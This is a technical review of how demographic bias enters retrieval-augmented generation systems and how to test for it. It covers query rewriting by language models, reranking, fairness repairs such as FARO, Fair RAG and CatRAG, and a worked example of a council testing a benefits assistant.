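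A search found no other 2026 study that gave retrieved documents to models this capable and compared demographic groups, though some may exist. The other experiments with documents mostly used older or smaller models. Hu and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o and Llama 2, and Zhang and colleagues' largest Llama is from 2024. Tikoo chose a small GPT model in 2026 to save money. Newer generators may well handle harmless documents better, as GPT-5.1's results suggest, but no one appears to have repeated the cleared-document tests on them. Berman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model that allowed it, so their results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

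## What if the language model itself directs the search?

One reason to blame the retriever is that it finishes before the language model writes anything. That was true in the tests by Oliveira and colleagues, whose system searched once with the user's own words and then wrote an answer. In many other systems, a language model writes the search query, decides whether to search, reorders the results, or searches again after reading the first ones. What the language model writes can then skew the set of documents.

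### One question through a loop

ChatGPT directs its own web searches. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the user's message into one or more queries for outside search providers, and may send more specific queries after reviewing the first results. In the page's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, and a follow-up query mentions CHS-114, which was not in the researcher's question.

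The system can also add personal details to a query. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants there. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of such details. A user's sex, age or ethnicity could get into a query the same way.

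The table follows an invented question, "I am a woman. Who is a famous scientist?", through a loop of this kind.

| Step | What the system does | What can happen to the group term |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The model searches or answers from memory. | If it answers from memory, the term can affect only the generator. |
| First query | The model writes "famous scientists" or "famous women scientists". | The first version drops the term. The second turns a description of the asker into part of the request. |
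| Search | The retriever returns passages for that query. | The retriever can react only to the words the model wrote. |
| Reranking | A model reorders the passages with the original message in view. | The term can have an effect here even if the query left it out. |
| Follow-up query | After reading about Marie Curie, the model searches for "Marie Curie discoveries". | The term is gone, but its effect on the first search remains. |
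| Answer | The model writes the answer. | The term can influence the choice of scientist again. |

If the first query is "famous women scientists", a retriever that returns only documents about women is working correctly. A tester who compared the documents retrieved for the two versions of the question would still record a large retrieval shift.

A model can also infer a group that the user never mentioned. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model guessed people's gender from their search histories. It did well overall, but its main errors were about people who did not fit the stereotype, such as a woman who searched for motorcycles or whiskey. A model may guess wrong even when the user states their identity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that one model, OLMo, often mentioned books, films and health risks associated with Black people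 after the user had specified a different race. Neither result is about the queries a model writes for a search engine. But if a model made the same mistakes when writing queries, the retriever would look for documents about the wrong group. A tester who checked only the user's message for group terms would not see why.

### An early comparison of designs

Wu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025, compared simple RAG with four more elaborate designs and with no retrieval. For each of 48 topics in the TREC data, they drew 100 pairs of Wikipedia articles, which gave 4,800 questions per scenario. The generator could pick either article as relevant to the topic, or answer "both", "neither" or "insufficient information". The gender test paired a man's article with a woman's, in four scenarios:

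- both articles are relevant
- neither is relevant
- only the woman's is relevant
- only the man's is relevant

A second test compared Europeans with non-Europeans. The retrievers were BM25 and two sizes of a dense retriever called E5, which supplied one, two or five documents. The generators were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The main results are for the smaller E5 with five documents and the smaller Llama.

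The designs differ in how much control the language model has. SKR decides for each question whether to retrieve anything. FLARE starts writing and searches when it is unsure of the next words. Iter-RetGen alternates between the two steps, so that a draft answer shapes the next search. Selective-Context searches once and then shortens the documents. The table shows the scenario in which neither article was relevant:

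| Design | Correct answers (gender test) | Gender disparity | Location disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 51.9% | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| Simple RAG | 21.6% | 0.169 | −0.048 |
| Shortened documents (Selective-Context) | 24.5% | 0.185 | −0.086 |
| Selective retrieval (SKR) | 35.4% | 0.034 | −0.073 |
| Retrieval when unsure (FLARE) | 65.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Repeated retrieval (Iter-RetGen) | 17.1% | 0.225 | −0.098 |

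To calculate the disparity, Wu and colleagues took the wrong answers that picked one person and subtracted the men's share from the women's. With simple RAG, 58.4% of these picks were women and 41.6% were men, hence 0.169. A positive score therefore means that the model wrongly called women relevant more often than men, which is a strange kind of advantage. (For location, positive scores mean more wrong picks of non-Europeans.)

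The measure does not account for how many wrong picks there were. In another test in the same paper, which used BBQ questions about rich and poor people, FLARE had a disparity of 0.71 when the right answer was "unknown", and simple RAG had 0.61, so FLARE looks more biased. But FLARE answered only 12.5% of these questions wrongly, compared with 37.9% for simple RAG. FLARE wrongly picked the poor in about 11% of them, and simple RAG did so in about 30%.

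Repeated retrieval had the largest disparity for both gender and location when neither article was relevant. Perhaps a draft that wrongly picked a woman led the next search to more text about her, but Wu and colleagues did not report the queries. In other scenarios, repeated retrieval did as well as simple RAG or better. Simple RAG was right 44.2% of the time when only the woman's article was relevant and 48.0% when only the man's was. With repeated retrieval, the figures were 47.8% and 47.6%.

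The low score for selective retrieval doesn't show that letting a model decide when to search makes a system fair. SKR did worse than simple RAG on location. Its gender score of 0.034 is also too close to the 0.065 without retrieval to tell the two apart, since each has a margin of error of at least 0.035.

Wu and colleagues also analysed the components separately and concluded that the retriever influenced fairness most, while the step that decides whether to search had little influence. That analysis covers only the gender test in which both articles were relevant. In that test, naming either person or answering "both" counted as correct, and the main results for all six designs fell between −0.022 and 0.024, so the decision step had little disparity to change. Where neither article was relevant, the same designs ranged from 0.034 to 0.225. The generator also mattered, as switching to the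 70-billion-parameter Llama moved the results towards men.

The paper's most informative experiment replaced the two retrieved documents with the articles about the two people. The disparity under simple RAG was −0.133 with the man's article first and −0.009 with the woman's first. Order alone therefore moved the result by 0.124, so any model that reranks documents can have considerable influence on the disparity. Averaging the two orders balances out this effect but still leaves a disparity of −0.071 in favour of men, which only the generator or the content of the articles can explain.

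*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* criticises comparisons of whole designs like these because they make it hard to isolate the effect of each component. This is a fair objection to the six-way table, since FLARE, for instance, differs from simple RAG in both when it searches and what it searches for.

### Rewritten queries and reordered results

Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) studied two of these steps separately in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, again with the TREC data. They used GPT-4o mini to turn lists of keywords into natural queries, such as "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". This more than doubled the relevance of BM25's top ten results, from 0.247 to 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fairness of exposure, also scored from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.336.

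Six language models, including three reasoning models, then reranked the top 500 results. Relevance usually improved, while fairness stayed between 0.333 and 0.344. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither helps nor harms fairness.

However, their fairness score combines eight attributes, including an article's age and its place in the alphabet, so it could hide a change in one of them. The paper reports each attribute separately only for a starting list that was already highly relevant, and only as fairness multiplied by relevance. Dividing by relevance gives a gender fairness of about 0.98 before reranking and between 0.90 and 0.98 after it, with a decline for five of the six models. The rerankers may therefore have made exposure by gender slightly less equal. They also could not have added documents that the first search missed.

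Rewriting can also remove features of the user's wording, but this doesn't necessarily equalise the results. Tang and colleagues translated health questions from African American Language into mainstream English before searching. The gap in search quality remained, and only the weaker retrievers improved. Either the translations were imperfect or part of the gap came from what the patients asked about.

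Goyal and colleagues had more success with biases unrelated to demographics, such as a preference for short documents. Simple rewriting by a language model cut the average score for four such biases from 8.72 to 4.02. The score is a t-statistic, which divides an average difference by its uncertainty, so it can fall because the bias shrank or because the results became noisier.

They also tested HyDE, a method in which the generator writes an imaginary document and the retriever finds real ones that resemble it. In the encyclopedia example, the imaginary document would probably describe Albert Einstein. The generator's habits would then determine which passages are retrieved, and anyone who looked only at those passages would attribute the bias to the retriever.

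### Search agents

Agents take these steps repeatedly and choose what to do next. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search at length and write reports, asks how much bias in early steps shapes later ones. A literature search found no study that varied the user's demographic group and logged the queries an agent wrote. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that demographic personas with no bearing on the task could reduce agents' performance by up to 26.2%. But the personas described the agents, not their users, and the study was not specific to search.

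The best model for a demographic test is an experiment on a different kind of bias. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, so that agents had little use for facts from their training. They logged every query, the documents it returned, the documents the agent opened and the final answer. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows how far this reduced correct answers, and how far it reduced the share of runs in which a search returned any evidence for the right answer, both in percentage points:

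| Model | Drop in correct answers | Drop in runs that found the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With the two GPT models, the suggestion often kept the evidence from appearing in the search results. With GLM-5 and Haiku, the evidence appeared as often as before, so the harm came later, when the agent chose what to open or how to use the evidence. All the agents used the same keyword search, which returns the same results for the same query, so the 55-point drop for Luna came entirely from how the model searched. If the suggestion had been a group term, comparing the retrieved documents would have made the retriever look like the source of the bias.

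Ranking also mattered more to agents than to a generator that receives everything at once. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two documents on the first results page, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong. Putting the latter first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 points for nine of the ten models. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one model. The two conditions differed in other ways too, and the agents could make only three tool calls. Still, an agent that picks documents from a list resembles a human reader, so exposure measures that give more weight to higher positions may suit agents better than simple RAG.

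### What "the retriever" can still mean

In a loop, "the retriever" can mean only the search tool, which takes a query and returns documents, or more broadly everything that determines which documents reach the answer, including the model that writes the queries. The evidence that the GPT models missed in Xiao and Yu's experiment was lost at retrieval in the broad sense, though the search tool treated every query alike. In that sense, bias can enter at retrieval and also come from the language model.

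The crossover test extends to this case if the tester can control separately whether each step receives the group term. If the steps are writing the query, reranking the documents and writing the answer, there are eight combinations. To test the search tool, the tester can save the queries and run them through a different tool. If the documents it returns are equally skewed, the wording of the queries or the corpus is more likely to be the cause than the search tool.

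Bias is harder to trace when the model searches in a loop, because changing the first query also changes what the model reads before it writes the second. Suppose a tester includes the group term only in the prompt for the first query, and the rate of biased answers rises by 8 percentage points when the later steps run freely. Suppose the rise is only 3 points when the tester instead replays the later queries from a run without the group term. The other 5 points then depend on the later searches, even though the group term appeared in only one prompt.

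In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type on research agents, again without demographic groups. They varied whether the agent chose its documents or they were chosen at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop searching or ran a fixed number of searches. They tested all four combinations over 4,800 runs and calculated the separate effects and the interaction with the same arithmetic as the crossover.

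In another test, they kept the available studies the same and listed either the supporting or the opposing ones first. This moved the average direction of the evidence the agents read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. Xiao and colleagues devised a way to correct for such skewed reading, but proved that such a correction cannot also reveal what caused the skew. If the correction works, it gives the same estimate however the agent searched, so the estimate cannot distinguish one way of searching from another. By the same reasoning, a corrected estimate of how many of the available documents concern women cannot show whether the query, the ranking or the decision to stop led an agent to read mostly about men.

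Outsiders often cannot run such tests on commercial systems. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), the publicly available Tongyi Deep Research shows its search queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the addresses of the pages it visits and summaries of their content. An auditor could see that Gemini had visited mostly pages about men, but not whether its search queries had specified men.

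## Does repairing the retriever repair the whole system?

Developers who can't trace a system's bias to its source can still change one component and see whether the answers improve. If a new retriever makes the answers fair, the documents must have enough influence to do so, but the old documents may not have caused the bias. The new ones could be offsetting a bias in the generator, as when Kim and colleagues balanced their systems' answers with embedders that favoured women. If the answers stay biased, the bias may come from elsewhere, or the new retriever may be as biased as the old one. To tell these explanations apart, the developers also have to check how the retrieved documents changed.

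### A reranker that changed little

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a graph-based reranker, a type companies use to improve accuracy, would make their Wikipedia system less sensitive to group terms. The reranker uses a network that links consecutive paragraphs of an article and any two passages that share enough distinctive words. The network had 20.4 million links, and comparing the passages to build it took about 71 minutes.

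For each question, the embedder picks 20 candidate passages. The reranker then averages each passage's distance from the question with the mean distance of the candidates linked to it, so a passage ranks higher if the passages linked to it are also close to the question. The top five go to the generator.

The researchers ran 99 questions with 21 group terms and three generators, with and without the reranker, for 12,474 evaluations. The answer changed in 64.5% of cases without the reranker and 64.6% with it (4,024 and 4,026 of 6,237). With the reranker, Llama, the 3-billion-parameter model, had 46 more changed answers, but Mistral had 39 fewer and Nemotron 5 fewer, so the totals were nearly equal.

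Only Llama's answers became significantly less stable (p = 0.0005). However, as in the sentiment test, the calculation treats every pair as independent, even though the 46 extra changes could come from as few as three questions. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence that graph reranking harms small models.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude from the reranker's failure that the fault lies in the embedder, since a reranker can't undo what happened before it. But the reranker would also have failed if the generators, which come after it, were reacting to the group term in the prompt, because no reranker can change that term.

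The reranker also didn't make retrieval more stable. The average overlap between the passages retrieved for the original and altered questions fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen to the answers if the passages stopped changing.

### What a reranker can reach

A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. Suppose it receives the top 20, and the most useful passage ranks third when the question has no group term. If adding a group term pushes the passage down to 12th, the reranker can move it back up, but if it drops to 25th, no later step can restore it. Filtering can't recover missing passages either, which is one reason it helped only partly in medical RAG.

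Even when the passage was still among the candidates, this reranker was unlikely to restore it. Its links contain no information about demographic groups, and it measured every distance from a query whose position the group term had already shifted.

A reranker trained for fairness did much better on a different kind of bias. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the correct answer to every question was that both the man and the woman fitted. When the system wrongly picked only one of them, it favoured men on some topics and women on others. The researchers trained a separate reranker for each topic:

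1. They measured which gender the system favoured on the topic.
2. They gave the generator each of the 30 retrieved documents by itself, five times, and counted how often it chose only the man or only the woman.
3. They trained the reranker to prefer documents that led the generator to choose the other gender, while keeping its scores close to the original ones.

They also tried other repairs on the same system. The table shows the average gap between the genders on the RoMQA questions, in percentage points:

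| Repair | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 55.1% |
| Retriever retrained once for all topics | 1.62 | 54.3% |
| Retriever retrained for each topic | 1.18 | 54.8% |
| Generator's word choices adjusted | 1.74 | 54.9% |
| One reranker for all topics | 1.75 | 55.5% |
| One reranker for each topic | 0.83 | 55.2% |

The separate rerankers cut the gap by 51%. On the TREC questions, which were not in their training data, they cut it by 40%, from 1.56 to 0.94 points, without reducing accuracy.

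A single reranker for all topics changed the same component and achieved nothing, because it pushed most topics towards men whether they needed it or not. The results therefore don't show that the original reranker was the source of the bias. The failed generator repair doesn't rule out the generator either, since that repair also had no information about which way to correct each topic. Getting that information took 150 generator replies for every training question.

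### Choosing documents by their predicted effect

FARO, the method in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also leaves the generator unchanged. It relies on the linear model described earlier, which predicts the bias of the answers from the group of the document in each position. FARO works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each position influences the answer by trying many mixes of documents.
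2. For each question, find the 20 most similar documents and label each one by group.
3. Add a bonus to the scores of one group's documents and subtract it from the other's. The bonus is larger in positions with more influence.
4. For each question, find the arrangement of documents with the highest total score.
5. Repeat with 81 different bonuses, and keep the most relevant selection whose predicted bias lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

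Suppose the encyclopedia system passes on two documents, and the first position has a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.2. With a bonus of 0.1 times the weight in favour of women, the scores are:

| Passage | Similarity | Score in first place | Score in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Isaac Newton | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Marie Curie | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

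Ordinary retrieval would return Einstein and Newton. FARO puts Curie first and Einstein second, because 0.72 + 0.69 is the highest total.

The next table shows the measured bias of the answers with five documents. Negative bias scores mean more men or more liberal answers. A relevance score of 1 means FARO chose the five most similar of the 20 documents, and 0 means it chose the five least similar.

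| Task and generator | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gender, Gemma 2 9B | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Gender, Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Gender, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |
| Politics, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Politics, Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Politics, Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
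| Politics, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |

FARO kept the measured bias within the limit of 0.1 in 17 of 24 tests using two, three or five documents. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, did so in 12. It kept slightly more relevant documents, but found no solution in two tests where FARO did. This is odd because linear programming considers every selection that FARO does, so the two programs may not have applied the limit in the same way.

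On gender, FARO mostly corrected a skew in the documents that came from a heavily male collection. In Qwen's political answers, however, most of the bias came from the generator. The political collection was evenly split and the retriever leaned only slightly liberal (−0.12), but Qwen scored −0.80 without documents. FARO still brought the answers close to neutral by changing what was retrieved, but it had to select mostly conservative documents to do so.

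Gemma's political answers barely changed, but the relevance of 1.00 means that FARO kept the documents ordinary retrieval would have chosen. The linear model must have wrongly predicted that these documents already met the limit. The result therefore doesn't show that retrieval can't change Gemma's bias.

FARO chooses the documents for the whole question set in less than half a second. Most of the computation is in the first step. With five documents, that step tries 243 mixes on 220 gender questions, which takes more than 53,000 answers for each generator. FARO also needs a group label for every document and enough relevant documents from both groups. With two documents per question, it brought gender bias within the limit for all four generators, but relevance fell to between 0.83 and 0.89. It is unknown whether the lower relevance made the answers worse, because either option was acceptable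 for every question.

The limit also applies only to the average, so a system can meet it while favouring men on some topics and women on others.

### Correcting the ranking and the generator together

Fair RAG (Haque et al., *Findings of ACL 2026*) corrects both stages without retraining either. Its reranker builds the list one document at a time and keeps the mix of groups close to a target at every point, so that no single group fills the top places.

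The system then measures the remaining skew with a version of NDKL, a standard score that compares the target with the mix in the first document, the first two, the first three and so on, giving earlier comparisons more weight. With an even target, two men followed by two women score 0.45, while the same four in alternating order score 0.28. Fair RAG's version adds a sign that shows which group is overrepresented.

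Finally, the system uses this score to make small corrections to the generator's decisions, mainly when the options have similar probabilities. For example, if the generator gives "surgeon" a probability of 52% and "physician" 48% for a woman's biography, a small correction could reverse the choice, but it would not change a choice at 90% to 10%.

Haque and colleagues tested Fair RAG on classifying people by occupation. Of the methods they compared, it had the least skewed rankings with both keyword and dense retrieval, and the smallest gap between groups in the final decisions. It largely preserved performance. Because the smaller gap reflects both corrections, it doesn't show what reranking would have achieved alone. The second correction appears to depend on the skew left in the list. If so, it wouldn't correct a generator that favoured men even when the list was perfectly balanced. The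 method also requires access to the generator's internal scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

*CatRAG* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested two corrections, separately and together. One changes the generator's word vectors, which are separate from the retriever's embedder. It keeps the directions in which occupations differ a lot and demographic words differ little. For example, suppose "man" is at (0, 1), "woman" at (0, −1), "doctor" at (1, 0.5) and "nurse" at (−1, −0.5). Keeping only the first coordinate makes "man" and "woman" identical but leaves "doctor" and "nurse" far apart.

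The other correction retrieves three passages from a collection chosen to counter stereotypes, with statements such as that a substantial fraction of nurses are men. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B on questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, where a bias score of 0 means no preference for stereotyped answers:

| Version | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no retrieval | 48.9% | 0.63 |
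| Changed word vectors only | 70.5% | 0.15 |
| Retrieval only | 65.3% | 0.24 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.01 |

The base model had no retriever, so its bias could only have come from the language model. Retrieval alone still removed 62% of it, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that a repair to one component can reduce bias that comes from another. Changing the word vectors alone removed 76%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because either correction can remove some of the same bias.

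Some of the improvement may not come from the passages. Ranjan and colleagues' prompt also tells the model to answer "Not enough information" when the evidence is insufficient, and the ablation doesn't test that instruction separately. The bias score also has a flaw. A score of 0.63 requires at least 63% of the base model's answers to match the stereotype, but only 51.1% of its answers were wrong, so at least about 12% must have been both stereotyped and correct.

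CatRAG takes 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the base model to answer a question, mostly because the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt. Its advantage over other methods also depends on the generator. When the generator was GPT-OSS-20B, a causal debiasing method did slightly better on gender questions, with 82.4% accuracy and a bias score of 0.04, compared with 81.2% and 0.06 for CatRAG.

### When fairer retrieval makes everyone's answers worse

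In the hospital study by Lunardi and colleagues, the ranking was unequal but the answers were not. Using 4,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, they made retrieval more diverse by choosing similar past cases partly at random. This made exposure by gender more even but lowered accuracy.

Accuracy differed by only one point between men and women, so there was almost nothing to repair. With 100 past cases and the most random setting, the difference disappeared, but accuracy was only 73% for both groups. That was about 17 points below ordinary retrieval with 100 cases (90%) and also below the 80% reached without any retrieval.

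Retrieving more cases without adding randomness evened out exposure with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Going from 5 cases to 100 improved the gender score from 0.32 to 0.22, where 0 is ideal, and the ethnicity score from 0.17 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. This may not work as well in other systems, because here each past case added only the name of a procedure to the prompt, not a long document.

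More diverse cases could still help patients whose illnesses look unusual. Lunardi and colleagues note that some rare procedures and atypical symptoms are more common in minority groups. Their test can't show this benefit clearly because it groups all non-white patients together and picks the wrong options at random, so many are easy to rule out.

### Removing group terms from the query

Oliveira and colleagues suggest removing demographic terms from a query before the embedder processes it, but they did not test this. Doing so would have tested their conclusion much better than graph reranking. Without the added term, the plain and altered questions are identical, so they retrieve the same passages. Any remaining difference between the answers must come from the generator, which still receives the full question, or from random variation. They would have needed to generate only 6,237 more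 answers, because the system had already retrieved the passages for the plain questions.

Deleting a demographic term from the query works as a permanent repair only when the term is irrelevant. If a system deletes "Black" from "Who is a famous Black scientist?", it searches for famous scientists and may find only Einstein and Newton. If it deletes "woman" from a doctor's question about sudden abdominal pain, the search may miss the guidance on ectopic pregnancy. The generator still receives the information that the patient is a woman, but it would have to rely on its training to identify the risk, which retrieval is supposed to make unnecessary.

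Filtering out a list of banned words would also delete "white" from "white blood cell count", and it would miss indirect signs of a person's group, such as names, dialect or a mention of prostate trouble. A language model could judge which terms matter to the question, but its own biases would then influence the search.

A system could instead search both with and without the term and combine the results. The passages for the plain question would then always be available, along with any advice specific to the group. This doubles the number of searches, and the reranker or generator still has to select the relevant passages.

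Oliveira and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on the group, so those questions can't be used to detect the harm that removal does. A retriever that ignored every group term would get a perfect stability score on them, even if it never found the guidance on ectopic pregnancy.

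## How should a whole pipeline be tested for demographic bias?

A stability test can miss harm, and so can any test that covers only one component or only the final answers.

### What partial tests miss

Many fairness benchmarks test a language model by itself. Such a test leaves out the operator's documents, so it can't detect a harmful passage in the corpus or a retriever that finds the wrong passages. Users of the system also rarely encounter the model without retrieved documents, and Kim and colleagues' generators behaved differently when given documents.

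A good result on one task also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 12 datasets, from court cases to film recommendations, and scored each model's fairness from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, second only to Claude 4, but 0.36 on clinical questions and 0.10 on a mental health dataset.

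The paper attributes a change in the models' ranking to giving more weight to datasets where bias does more harm. However, its "unweighted" scores are just the BBQ scores multiplied by 100. A true unweighted average of the 12 datasets is within about 3 points of the weighted score for every model. The ranking changed mainly because 12 datasets replaced one, which is a good reason not to rely on a single benchmark.

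A test of the retriever alone shows which passages changed, but not whether anyone got worse advice. It also misses whatever the generator adds, such as a stereotype prompted by a harmless text on soul food. Oliveira and colleagues give the same warning, which is sound even though the 74.3% figure behind it is weak evidence.

A team that can run only one test should test the final answers, because those are what users receive. But this test doesn't identify which component to repair, and it can miss biases that cancel out. If an embedder that favours women offsets a generator that favours men, the answers look balanced until someone replaces either component.

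### Defining the harm

A fuller test defines the harm, selects suitable questions, logs every step, tests the parts and then the whole, and starts again when something changes. Suppose a city council wants to launch an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. The assistant searches official guidance and charity leaflets, then passes the top five passages to a generator. (The council, its rules and its results are all invented.)

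The council first has to decide which errors matter, since many changed answers are only reworded. Mekky and colleagues sort uses of language models into three levels of harm. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health are in the most serious level, weighted 3, and general chatbots are in the mildest, weighted 1. The council's assistant is a chatbot, but a wrong answer could cost a family its heating money, so that label is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Mekky and colleagues allow for such differences within a category, rating translation as moderate in general but saying that medical translation would be severe.

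Measuring harm also requires a baseline. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), it can be hard to agree on a baseline when the harm is a gap between groups. The council uses its own rules as the baseline and counts an answer as harmful if someone who followed it would miss a deadline or lose money they were entitled to.

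The council will postpone the launch if a group term raises the rate of harmful answers by more than 2 percentage points compared with a neutral phrase of the same length. It sets this limit before testing so that nobody can choose a limit that the results already meet.

### Choosing the questions

The right answer to many benefits questions depends on age, sex or nationality. Two experienced advisers therefore answer each candidate question separately for each group, and the council keeps only the questions for which all the answers agree.

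They reject "What help can I get with heating?" for the age test because pensioners get an extra payment. They also reject "Somali" because, unlike "Black", it can describe either ethnicity or nationality, and residence status can affect what a person may claim.

The council decides to keep 400 questions and write each one in three versions: plain, with "I am Black" in front, and with "I am busy" in front. It puts the rejected questions into a second test, which checks that the assistant tells pensioners about their extra payment.

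### Logging queries and documents

For each version, the log records the query that reached the search tool, the retrieved passages in order, the full prompt and the answer. It also identifies the generator, embedder, corpus and prompt used. The query needs its own entry because some systems rewrite the user's message before searching.

Here are shortened entries for the question "The council refused my heating grant. How long do I have to appeal?" The correct answer is 30 days.

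| Logged item | Plain | "I am Black" | "I am busy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query sent | Question only | Whole message | Whole message |
| Passages, in order | G12, G14, G03, L07, G21 | D04, G14, L07, G03, G21 | G14, G12, G03, L07, G30 |
| Overlap with plain | n/a | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Deadline in the answer | 30 days | 3 months | 30 days |
| Advisers' grade | Correct | Harmful | Correct |

Passage G12 gives the deadline for appeals. When the query included "I am Black", passage D04 replaced it. D04 explains how to complain about discrimination, which must be done within three months, and the generator gave that limit as the deadline for appeals. A user who trusted the answer could appeal two months too late.

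The council decides to save all the passages for reuse and to have the advisers grade the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them. One bad entry could be a fluke, so the council doesn't change anything yet.

### Testing the parts, then the whole

To check the retriever, the council first tests whether the passage with the answer reaches the top five. It does for 96% of the plain questions, 95% of those with "I am busy" and 87% of those with "I am Black". To check the generator, the council gives it the passages saved for the plain question and changes only the prompt's wording. Harmful answers rise from 4% to 5% when the prompt includes "I am Black".

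*Decision:* the council keeps the generator for now and concentrates on the search.

The whole pipeline gives harmful answers to 4% of the plain questions, 5% of those with "I am busy" and 11% of those with "I am Black". The crossover test gives the retriever and the generator different versions of the question. Adding "I am Black" only to the retriever's version raises the rate from 4% to 9%, while adding it only to the generator's version raises it to 5%. These two effects account for 6 of the 7 points between 4% and 11%, and the remaining point appears only when both components receive the term.

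The group term adds 6 points compared with the neutral phrase, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Even the low end of that range, 2.3 points, is over the limit.

The council decides to postpone the launch and change the search. The search now runs both with and without the user's description of themselves and combines the results.

After the repair, the rate is 5% with either phrase. That looks like a pass, but the margin for the difference is still about 3 points, so the true gap could be over the limit. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 900 questions. (These margins treat the two versions as separate samples. Because both use the same questions, the true margins are usually somewhat narrower.)

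The council decides to write 500 new questions before launch. These also test whether the repair works on questions the team did not see while designing it.

A swapped sentence is still an artificial way to reveal someone's identity. Few people begin a question about heating by stating their ethnicity, but many write in a dialect or mention a place of worship. NIST therefore recommends field tests with members of different groups, in addition to tests using prompts that differ only in a group term. The council could run a pilot through community organisations and have advisers check the answers before anyone acts on them.

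### Repeating the test after a change

Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and pipeline separately. The best evidence for this is that the two Llama 3 models agreed with equally few stereotypes without documents, but their agreement rates differed by 20 points when they were given the same documents.

The saved log makes some of this cheaper:

- **New generator or new prompt:** the saved passages remain valid, so only the answers need a new run. If the language model also writes the search queries, the searches need one too.
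- **New embedder:** every search and every answer needs a new run.
- **New documents:** the team repeats all the searches, then generates new answers wherever the passages changed. If a rule has changed, the advisers also have to update the correct answer.

A company that hosts a language model may update the model without changing the model's name. The operator can keep using one version where the company allows this, or run a small sample of the questions every week to check for changes.

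When a cheaper generator comes out, the council gives it the saved passages. Harmful answers rise to 9% with "I am Black" but stay at 5% with "I am busy", so the council keeps the old generator.

### Why 2,100 pairs can be worth only 420

Tests with swapped terms often look more precise than they are. Oliveira and colleagues found that the number of toxic comments retrieved changed in 29.14% of 2,100 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be

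1.96 × √(0.2914 × 0.7086 / 2,100) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

But the pairs came from only 100 texts, each with 21 group terms. For some texts, several comments have nearly equal similarity scores, so almost any added words will change which ones the retriever selects. For others, the top comments score far above the rest, so hardly any term makes a difference. After a tester sees the results for a text's first few terms, the remaining terms therefore add less information.

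Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per text, and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same text. If ρ is 0, variants of the same text are no more alike than variants of different texts, and if ρ is 1, they always change together. Oliveira and colleagues do not report ρ. If we assume it is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5. The 2,100 pairs then carry as much information as 2,100 / 5 = 420 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.3 points.

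More terms barely help, while more texts do:

| Design (ρ = 0.2) | Pairs | Effective sample | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 texts, 21 terms | 2,100 | 420 | 4.3 |
| 100 texts, 42 terms | 4,200 | 457 | 4.2 |
| 200 texts, 21 terms | 4,200 | 840 | 3.1 |
| 2,100 texts, 1 term | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1.9 |

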